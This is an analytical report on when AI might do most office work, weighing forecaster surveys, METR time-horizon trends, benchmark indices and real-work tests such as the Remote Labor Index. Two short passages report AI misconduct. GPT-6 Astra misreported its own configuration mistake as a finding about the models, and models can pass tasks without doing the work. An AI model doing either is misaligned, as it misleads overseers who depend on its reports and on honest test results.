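Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, judges in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what they predicted for the next six months usually took between six and 18. If Hassabis's two to three years also took up to three times as long, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. However, Todd's rule comes from much shorter forecasts, and nobody has tested it over periods of that length.

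### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

Company leaders see unreleased models, internal test results and research plans months before outsiders do, so they should be better at predicting what the next model will do. They know much less about what an insurance office or a planning department needs from an employee.

Company leaders benefit from predicting that AGI will arrive soon. The prospect of AGI helps a company attract investors and recruits, and it makes rivals' customers nervous about choosing the wrong supplier. A leader can sincerely believe a bold forecast and still have the job partly because they have held that view for years.

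Ordinary employees have less reason than its leaders to promote a company in public, and many also expect rapid change. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and calls on the American government to help develop ways to slow progress deliberately. A slowdown would probably cost the signatories money, so self-interest does not easily explain their concern. But they may have joined these companies because they already expected powerful AI soon, and they work among people who expect the same.

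Field, Douglas and Krueger found a similar divide when they interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that AI progress would become explosive. The interviews do not establish whether company researchers were less sceptical because of what they see at work or because of the kind of person who takes such a job.

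The Anthropic survey suggests that experience explains some of the difference. Among people who used AI at work, 59 percent of Anthropic staff but only 26 percent of American adults said it cut the time for a suitable task by at least three quarters. Anthropic's staff may use the tools more skilfully, or do work that suits the tools better. The second possibility weakens the survey as evidence about office work. Among American workers, a group that includes nurses and builders as well as clerks, only 5 percent expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own job by 2030.

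### How the forecasts have scored

The table compares forecasts on several questions about AI with what happened. FrontierMath tests research-level mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. The time horizon is the length of software task that AI completes with 80 percent success, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
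| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average forecast) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | 3.4 hours (experts) and 3.5 hours (superforecasters) by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
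| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The time-horizon forecast went out of date while the survey was still open. When the Forecasting Research Institute began collecting answers on 20 April, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours. Eighteen days later, METR, the research organization that runs the test, added a new Anthropic model that had almost reached the level both surveyed groups expected for December.

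The biggest surprise came in mathematics, where AI solved, or substantially helped to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert on LEAP had given a 60 percent chance of this happening by 2040. That forecast allowed for a result this early, but it left a 40 percent chance that the result would take over 14 years longer than it did. Todd had given only a 7 percent chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

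Todd judges that superforecasters did worse than AI experts over the last 18 months, and that the public also did badly. In the Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had greatly underestimated its chances, but the experts were closer.

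In other comparisons, the experts were less accurate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reviews forecasting contests on AI benchmarks from 2021 and 2023. Progress was faster than forecast both times, and in the 2023 contest experts underestimated it even more than the other forecasters did. The results do not support a rule that officials should always trust one group over the other.

Superforecasters may struggle to forecast AI because they tend to start from base rates and expect the world to change slowly. That approach is sensible for coups and elections but can lead to large errors when a quantity doubles every few months. Their views have changed considerably since the 2022 tournament, when they put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 20 percent. In spring 2026 their median forecast implied about twice that chance, although the two questions defined AGI differently. They now expect AI to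 manage eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect.

Forecasters remain sceptical of a sudden acceleration in AI development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites forecasts of whether six years of progress might happen in two. AI forecasting experts gave this a 20 percent chance, and superforecasters gave it 8 percent.

### Why a good short-term record may not carry over

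Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, but moving all their dates earlier to compensate works only if the remaining obstacles to AGI are overcome at the same pace as the benchmarks. That cannot be inferred from scores on a mathematics test. If progress ran at twice the speed that the LEAP experts assumed, for example, their median of 2050, which was 24 years away in 2026, would move to 2038.

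The misses in the table are also less independent than they look. Todd traces many of his own to one mistake. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and several of his forecasts were wrong for the same reason. A forecaster learns only one lesson from several misses that share a wrong assumption, and could make the same kind of error at the next slowdown or speed-up.

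Most of these questions had a clear answer within two years, but the capability milestone covers hundreds of jobs, and people will argue about whether AI has reached it. Companies can also work directly towards a better benchmark score, but no comparable test covers the work of an office manager who has to remember last year's dispute with a supplier and know which colleague to ask about it.

The cautious forecasters have so far been right about the economy. Todd notes that most of them expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and none have appeared. A forecaster could therefore have greatly underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve and still have correctly predicted its effect on jobs. That record supports caution about the deployment milestone more than about the capability milestone.

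But the gap forecasters expect between tests and real work can also turn out to be small. Todd had thought that AI might solve hard problems with known answers long before it made original discoveries. In mathematics, original discoveries followed within months. Judging whether office work will follow the same pattern requires evidence about office tasks, which opinion surveys don't provide.

### How much many opinions are worth

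The 2047 date is based on answers from 1,714 researchers, and the large sample makes it look precise. Averaging many guesses cancels out errors in opposite directions, but it doesn't correct an error that everyone shares.

Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Their average is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. For 1,714 people, that is about five independent forecasters if the correlation is 0.2 and about 20 if it is 0.05. These values are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the true correlation for AI timelines, but even with a small correlation, most of the extra respondents add little accuracy.

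The forecasts are probably correlated to some degree, because AI researchers read the same papers, use the same models and saw ChatGPT launch in the same week. Many forecasters also know one another's work. Todd, for example, sits on the LEAP panel, scored its forecasts, and co-founded the organisation whose review reports the Metaculus estimate. People can also misjudge how much their colleagues agree with them. In the 2023 survey, 44 percent of respondents thought their view on high-level machine intelligence differed "not much" from the typical researcher's, although individual forecasts varied enormously.

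Opinion surveys are still useful evidence. They show that many well-informed people think an early date is possible, so an official would be wrong to dismiss it as a fringe view. Repeated surveys of the same people, such as LEAP, also show how much each new development changes their minds. Insiders' forecasts may reflect results that their companies have not published.

Surveys, panels and leaders' statements are much weaker as confirmation of a forecast that rests on public evidence. In November 2026, Legg, Sentinel and the AI Futures Project all gave dates around 2027 or 2028. Before counting these as three separate reasons to expect AI soon, an official should find out whether each had evidence the others lacked.

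## Extrapolating trends in AI capability

Many forecasts that point to 2027 or 2028 draw on METR's chart of how long a software task each new model can complete. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called the test behind the chart the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. People often share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large fraction of knowledge workers.

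### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a three-second task, the model must pick out which of four files contains a certain kind of program. In a 56-minute task, it must write code to convert data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, it must make a financial trading simulator run 30 times faster.

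METR first pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks in the original study, nobody had a measured time and the researchers estimated one. Each AI agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model:

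p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 80 percent.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so it does not have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

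### From two seconds to 16 hours

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50 percent horizon of two seconds. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They also saw signs of faster growth since 2024.

Later data confirmed the faster growth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger task set, with 31 long tasks instead of 14. On this set, the horizon had doubled every 197 days over the whole period, but every 131 days since 2023.

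That month Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in May METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and got a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The same model's 80 percent horizon was 3.1 hours. The rise from o3's 110 minutes to 16 hours is just over three doublings in about 13 months, so the recent pace is close to one doubling every four months.

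METR has since changed the test. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a new set of evaluations with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

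### Extrapolating to a month of work

If a horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a target is

doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon).

To reach a working month, about 167 hours, the horizon has to grow 10.4-fold from the May 2026 figure of 16 hours, which is 3.4 doublings. That takes 13.5 months at four months per doubling and nearly 24 months at seven. At 80 percent success, the horizon starts at 3.1 hours and needs 5.8 doublings, which take 23 to 40 months at the same rates.

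| Success rate required | Horizon in May 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Date if it doubles every four months | Date if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 5.8 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| 99% (illustration) | About 4 minutes | 11.2 | Early 2030 | Late 2032 |

METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks and one faulty task could change the result. The last row is therefore calculated from the fitted curve. The 50 and 80 percent horizons imply a slope (β) of about 0.84, and a curve with that slope reaches 99 percent at about four minutes. The row also assumes that the slope stays the same as models improve. The figure is rough, but it shows how much the horizon depends on the reliability an employer needs. A research team might accept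 a draft program that works half the time, but a payroll office needs nearly every payment to be correct.

Kwa and colleagues made the same kind of extrapolation in 2025 and estimated that AI would reach a month-long horizon at 50 percent success between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Extrapolations now give earlier dates because the horizon has since grown faster than their long-run trend.

The starting figure is also uncertain. If the true horizon in May was 55 hours, the top of the confidence interval, the four-month trend would reach 167 hours in November 2026. If the horizon was 8.5 hours, it would do so in October 2027. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data allowing for errors in the human task times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons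 could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the dates by about five months on the faster trend and eight on the slower one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time. Once models get nearly everything right, the test is saturated, and a better model cannot get a noticeably higher score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath and 99.9 percent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, so neither test can measure much further progress. The model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, so that test can still measure some improvement.

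The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI gives each benchmark a difficulty score and each model an ability score, choosing the scores that best fit all the results at once. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared on one scale, provided that results from other models link their tests. Similarly, pupils who sat different exams can be compared using the results of pupils who sat both.

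The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have recently improved at about twice their earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

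At 14 points a year, the record would reach 202 in November 2028 and 244 in November 2031. We cannot use this projection to date the capability milestone, because nobody knows what score an AI would need to do most office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the two models at the top of the index on Epoch AI's own tasks, and both fell short of the organisation's standard for an employee.

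More data would not fix this. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a statement about the speed of progress needs a scale on which each unit means the same improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. AI has no such scale. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. A 14-point rise might mean that AI can do a few more office tasks, or that it has gained the last skill it needed to do whole jobs. The index also depends on which subjects its benchmarks cover. If they cover a lot of mathematics and very little negotiation with suppliers, a model's score can rise quickly while the model gets no closer to doing a purchasing manager's job.

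### Whether a long horizon amounts to replacing a worker

METR itself rejects the idea that an AI with an eight-hour horizon could do the work of any eight-hour day. The people it times are skilled but know nothing about the project beforehand, like a new freelancer. A long-serving employee does the same work much faster.

Kwa and colleagues measured this difference on a small set of repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI's success rate matched what the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio held for long projects, an insider could do an outsider's 167 hours of work in about 9 to 33 hours. To do an experienced employee's month of work, an AI would need a horizon of roughly 800 to 3,000 hours, which would add 9 to 17 months to the forecast on the faster trend and 16 to 29 months on the slower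 one. Software maintenance may be an extreme case, though, and a company could narrow the gap by giving the AI its records.

In another respect, requiring a month-long horizon is too strict for much office work. METR counts a task as long only if people cannot easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a thousand one-hour tasks. To replace an insurance clerk who settles 30 unrelated claims a day, AI would need a horizon of perhaps 15 minutes, but also very high reliability and the judgment to refer unusual cases to someone else. The date when AI reaches a month-long horizon at 50 percent reliability is almost irrelevant to that job. It matters more for running an office relocation, where a mistake in the first week may not show up until the fourth.

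So no single time horizon marks the point at which AI could replace most office work. An official could still apply the trend to one occupation at a time by asking how long its longest tasks are that can't be split up, how often errors are acceptable, and how much a newcomer would have to learn before doing the job.

### Whether software tasks represent office work

The chart covers programming and closely related work, which suits AI unusually well. A computer can check whether code runs, so companies can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the ones that succeed. This method, called reinforcement learning, is harder to use when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm.

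METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less detailed data to test whether the trend appears in other kinds of task, including driving and using a computer through its screen. Horizons grew exponentially in other fields too, but their levels differed greatly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

If office horizons are shorter than the software one but grow at the same speed, the milestone comes later. A horizon ten times shorter requires 3.3 extra doublings, which take 13 months on the faster trend and 23 on the slower one. For a horizon a hundred times shorter, the delay is 27 or 47 months. Even that would not postpone the milestone to mid-century, so the sceptical case holds only if office horizons are also growing more slowly.

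The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that they are, at least for research work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data that OpenAI and Google published on how their models perform on staff's real tasks with the METR horizons he estimates for the same models from their ECI scores. At 80 percent success, the estimated METR horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. His numbers imply internal horizons of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts.

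Naam answers several objections to his comparison. The ECI may be a poor basis for the conversion, and Anthropic, which has published less of this kind of data, could be well ahead of both companies. Some of the staff's requests may be impossible. If one in five were impossible, even a perfect AI could not complete more than 80 percent of them, and the measured 80 percent horizon would look very short however capable the AI was. These objections could shrink the 33-fold gap considerably, but they are less likely to account for all of it. The evidence of slower growth matters more for the forecast, but it is weaker because it covers only four months at one company.

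METR's evidence is mixed. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them just as quickly. However, even the messier tasks had clear instructions and automatic marking, and METR later found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result. In the November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

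Planning, judging arguments and deciding what is worth doing make up more of a senior official's job than a bookkeeper's. The software trend is therefore a better guide to routine office work with checkable results than to management.

### Whether growth is faster than exponential

If AI's time horizon grows exponentially, each doubling takes the same amount of time, but some forecasters expect each doubling to be faster than the last. They argue that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year project, whereas going from one minute to two may require learning something new. If AI ever outperforms people at projects of every length, its horizon will also be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches.

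Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The horizon would then reach 167 hours at 50 percent success in 12 months instead of 13.5, and at 99 percent success in 28 months instead of 45. It would become infinite after 40 months. The shape of the curve therefore has little effect on the nearest date in the table but changes the furthest one by well over a year.

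METR found in 2025 that a plain exponential fitted the data up to that March much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth has sped up since then. Doubling times may be steadily shrinking, or growth may have sped up just once, around 2024, when companies began using much more reinforcement learning.

An exchange from August 2025 shows how hard it is to judge the trend from a few models. A post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave GPT-5's 80 percent horizon as 25 minutes. A commenter took this as strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, which showed four hours by the end of 2025, and could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon by then. None did, as far as METR's published results show, but by May 2026 the figure was 3.1 hours, more than seven times GPT-5's. The commenter was right about the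 deadline but did not anticipate how close models would come to four hours a few months later.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) suggests another reason for caution. It re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could make progress look faster while models were crossing the range from two to 30 minutes, but it can't explain the growth since o3, which had already passed that range.

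The strongest argument for a further speed-up is that AI now helps build its successors. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra calculates that if this effect compounds, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

### Whether anyone can still measure the longest tasks

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite before the November update take people 16 hours or more. A model's horizon beyond that point depends on a few results, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In February, METR (2026) reported that its enlarged suite was already nearly saturated. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent but affected older ones less. A choice of statistical method that hardly mattered in 2024 can now change the result noticeably.

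Longer tasks are expensive to make. The human attempts in the 2025 study took a total of 2,529 hours, enough time for only 15 attempts at month-long tasks. METR partly avoids this cost in its new tasks by relying on estimates of how long people would take. The estimates may be wrong, and the only way to check them is to have people do the tasks, which is slow and expensive.

Scores can also be too high. A test is contaminated if the model's training data contained the answers. SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, takes its problems from public software projects, where the solutions are also public. METR keeps some of its tasks private to prevent contamination. A model may also find a way to pass a task without doing the work, so METR's staff review suspicious runs before publishing a result.

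By the time the horizon reaches a month, METR may be unable to measure it to within a factor of three. In that case, a government waiting for a precise measurement would not get one from this test.

### What could slow the trend

The trend has continued while companies have put far more computing power, electricity, data and money into AI every year. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* is the best-known estimate of how long they can keep doing so. It is more than two years old, so its figures are only a rough guide.

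| Input | Epoch AI's estimate in 2024 | What might extend the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The largest training run could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030 | More chip factories, more efficient training |
| Electricity | The tightest of the physical limits, binding around 2030 | Spreading one training run over several sites |
| Data | Companies will have used all public human-written text at some time between 2026 and 2032 | Images and video, text written by AI, practice on tasks with checkable answers |
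| Finance | The cost of the largest training run grew 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027 | Revenue from AI products |

The financial limit depends on what investors believe. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion in 2027 to $14 billion in 2030 and $80 billion in 2032. Companies can pay that only if AI earns a great deal or investors stay confident that it will.

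Growth could also slow before any of these inputs runs out. Part of the recent speed-up probably came from moving computing power into reinforcement learning. A company can raise reinforcement learning's share of its computing power from a few percent to half only once, and must then buy more chips to keep growing at the same pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments may also slow AI research later, even though it has not prevented the recent acceleration.

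A slowdown would delay the later dates in the extrapolation more than the earlier ones. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months until the end of 2027 and every eight months after that. AI would still reach a month-long horizon at 50 percent success in June 2027. At 80 percent success, the date would move from April to July 2028, and at 99 percent, from early 2030 to early 2032.

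## Tests of AI on real office work

Forecasts based on programming tests assume that AI's progress in software will carry over to other work. A more direct method is to give AI real work and ask whether a client or manager would accept the result. AI still fails most of the time on two demanding tests of this kind, though its success rate on one rose sixfold in about eight months.

### Freelance projects

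The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) tests whether AI can complete whole projects that professionals have already done. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 of these projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. Each project consists of a written brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the largest took over 100 hours and cost more than $10,000.

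An AI agent receives the brief and the files for each project. Three human judges compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but an AI's design could satisfy the items on a list and still fall short of professional standards, so the judges assess each project as a whole.

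The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, runs the test with the data company Scale AI. When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 was passing 15.8 percent, according to the center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The first published figure was 16.1 percent, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. The latest available scores are from July, so they do not cover Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

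| System | Automation rate | Set-up | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | Original | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | 6.3% | New | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 8.3% | New | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | New | $150 |

Better models may not account for the whole rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent, which reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision until it approved the work or the money ran out. The older systems' scores come from the older set-ups, so the published results can't show how much these changes helped. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are easier to compare because both used the new set-up. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high, but it had three times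 the budget because it costs more to run.

The score is also based on only about 38 successful projects, so chance alone could have moved it by about five percentage points in either direction.

Extrapolating the odds of success (the ratio of passes to failures) works better than extrapolating the percentage, which cannot exceed 100. The odds rose about 7.3-fold between October and July, and would have to rise another 5.3-fold for AI to pass half the projects and 48-fold for it to pass 90 percent. At the same pace, AI would reach these levels around January and October 2027. If better models raised the odds only 2.7-fold and the new set-up accounted for the rest, the dates would be August 2027 and early 2029. These dates are only illustrations, because they depend on two scores from different set-ups.

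Passing 90 percent of these projects would differ from reaching the capability milestone, because the RLI contains a lot of 3D design, architecture, animation and audio work, which few offices do. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the early agents' successes included report writing and data retrieval, which are much closer to ordinary office work. The overall score may therefore understate what AI can do in a typical office. Among the failed projects, the most common problem was amateurish quality, at 46 percent, and 36 percent were incomplete.

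The projects also do not fit the time-horizon approach, because AI is no less likely to succeed on those that took people longer. Current models can finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe music that a professional could write down quickly. An employer cannot infer from a longer time horizon on software tasks which of these projects AI can do.

### Why an automated judge overrated newer models

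Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to test whether it could replace human judges. The AI judge opened both versions of each project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it passed about 3 percent of the work of four earlier systems, close to the human judges' 3.3 percent. They then used it to judge work by two newer models.

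| Model | Passed by human judges | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

To check an architect's 3D model properly, a judge has to open it in the right program and inspect it from several sides. Today's agents are weakest at this kind of computer use, so an AI judge can miss the same faults as the AI that did the work. One project was to produce a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed, which a judge that looked only at the picture would miss.

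The newer models' work probably also looked better on the surface than the work the researchers had used to set the judge's strictness. The judge still ranked the models in almost the right order, so it is useful for telling which of two models is better. But it overestimated the share of projects Opus 4.8 could do, putting it at nearly one in five when the true figure was one in twelve.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

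In one Epoch AI project, the people who grade the AI's work are the people who would have to use it. The project grew out of Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, for which the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his own regular tasks. The agents failed all of them, though Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version with five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch AI grades each result against a rubric of the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. The AI has to gather context and use the necessary tools, as an employee would.

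In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the six models tested, each meeting an average of 65 percent of the requirements. Epoch AI would hand over a task only to a model that met all of them, and it would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

An AI that scores 65 percent may be less than 65 percent of the way to doing the job, because the remaining requirements may be the hardest. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who received this report would have to find the mistake, repeat the experiment and rewrite the conclusions, which might take longer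 than doing the work from scratch.

In a graphic design task, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of the organisation's style, but the model produced a chart cluttered with information, while a human designer made a simple one. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement or learning a pattern from examples.

Epoch AI has already removed one task from the test. Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates this step in its daily work. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but the average score could then stay at 65 percent while AI took over more of the staff's work, so the list of removed tasks is as informative as the average.

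In November, all six models that Hong tested, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, still fell short of the employee standard. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, however, advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". Hong's result and OpenAI's claim could both be right, because a spreadsheet can meet industry standards for layout and formulas and still answer the wrong question.

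Epoch AI is a research organisation with high standards, and much of its work requires more judgement than processing invoices. Its results are good evidence that AI cannot yet replace Epoch's researchers, but much weaker evidence that AI cannot yet replace payroll clerks.

### Why other tests give much higher scores

GDPval, a test by OpenAI, covers tasks that many occupations share, such as writing, web searches and administration. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues noted that AI was already close to human level on GDPval, although no agent could then pass more than 2.5 percent of the Remote Labor Index (RLI). Another high score is GPT-6 Astra's 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. OpenAI reports that the model took about 40 minutes per task.

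Much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. An RLI project is a whole job, while a GDPval task is more like one part of a working day. Test designers also disagree about which fields to include. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticises GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, finance and law. It deliberately leaves out government, so a high GDPx score would be weak evidence of how well AI could do the work of a benefits office.

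Many tests also supply all the information that the AI needs. An AI can answer a complaint well if someone attaches the customer's letter, the relevant policy and last year's correspondence, but an employee has to realise that last year's correspondence exists and find it. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a February 2026 report by Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI concluded that progress on such tests will be accompanied by greater economic usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation. The RLI has this weakness too, because every brief has to contain enough information to complete the project.

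The scoring method can greatly change a result. Epoch AI gives partial credit for each requirement met, while the RLI counts a project only if a client would accept all of it. The models that scored 65 percent with Epoch AI in October would have scored zero under the RLI's rule, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back everything they produced.

The number of attempts allowed also affects the score. If a model succeeds on 30 percent of its attempts at a task, and each attempt is independent, it has an 83 percent chance of passing a test that requires only one success in five attempts. An employer would benefit from the extra attempts only if someone could tell which one was right. Better tools can make a similar difference. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a particularly powerful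 set of tools and 63 percent with the standard set.

Most headline scores also leave out cost, which is part of the capability milestone. Suppose a client tries AI first on every project and hires a freelancer whenever the AI fails. This saves money on average only if an attempt costs less than the AI's success rate times the freelancer's price. At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8 percent, an attempt on a $200 project would have to cost less than $32, even if checking the result were free. The spending limit in the July test was $150, although the agent did not always reach it. A client could do better by using AI only for the kinds of project where it usually succeeds. Kan and colleagues also consider the newer Fable 5.2 too expensive for many tasks.

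### Ten linked steps

An AI that does most parts of a job well may still replace few workers. Suppose an official processes grant applications in ten steps, from checking eligibility to arranging the payment, and a mistake at any step spoils the result. If an AI gets each step right 95 percent of the time and nobody checks its work, the chance that it gets all ten right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

It would therefore mishandle four applications in ten. To get 95 percent of applications right, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.5 percent of the time, which means making roughly a tenth as many mistakes.

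Checking can improve the result a great deal. Suppose a checker examines each step before the next one begins and catches a share c of the mistakes. The AI then tries the step again, with the same chance of success, p, as before. With one retry, the chance that the step ends up right is

p + (1 − p) × c × p.

The first term is the chance that the AI succeeds on the first try. The second is the chance that it fails, the checker notices and the retry works. The table assumes that the checker never rejects correct work.

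| Checking | Each step ends up right | All ten steps end up right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
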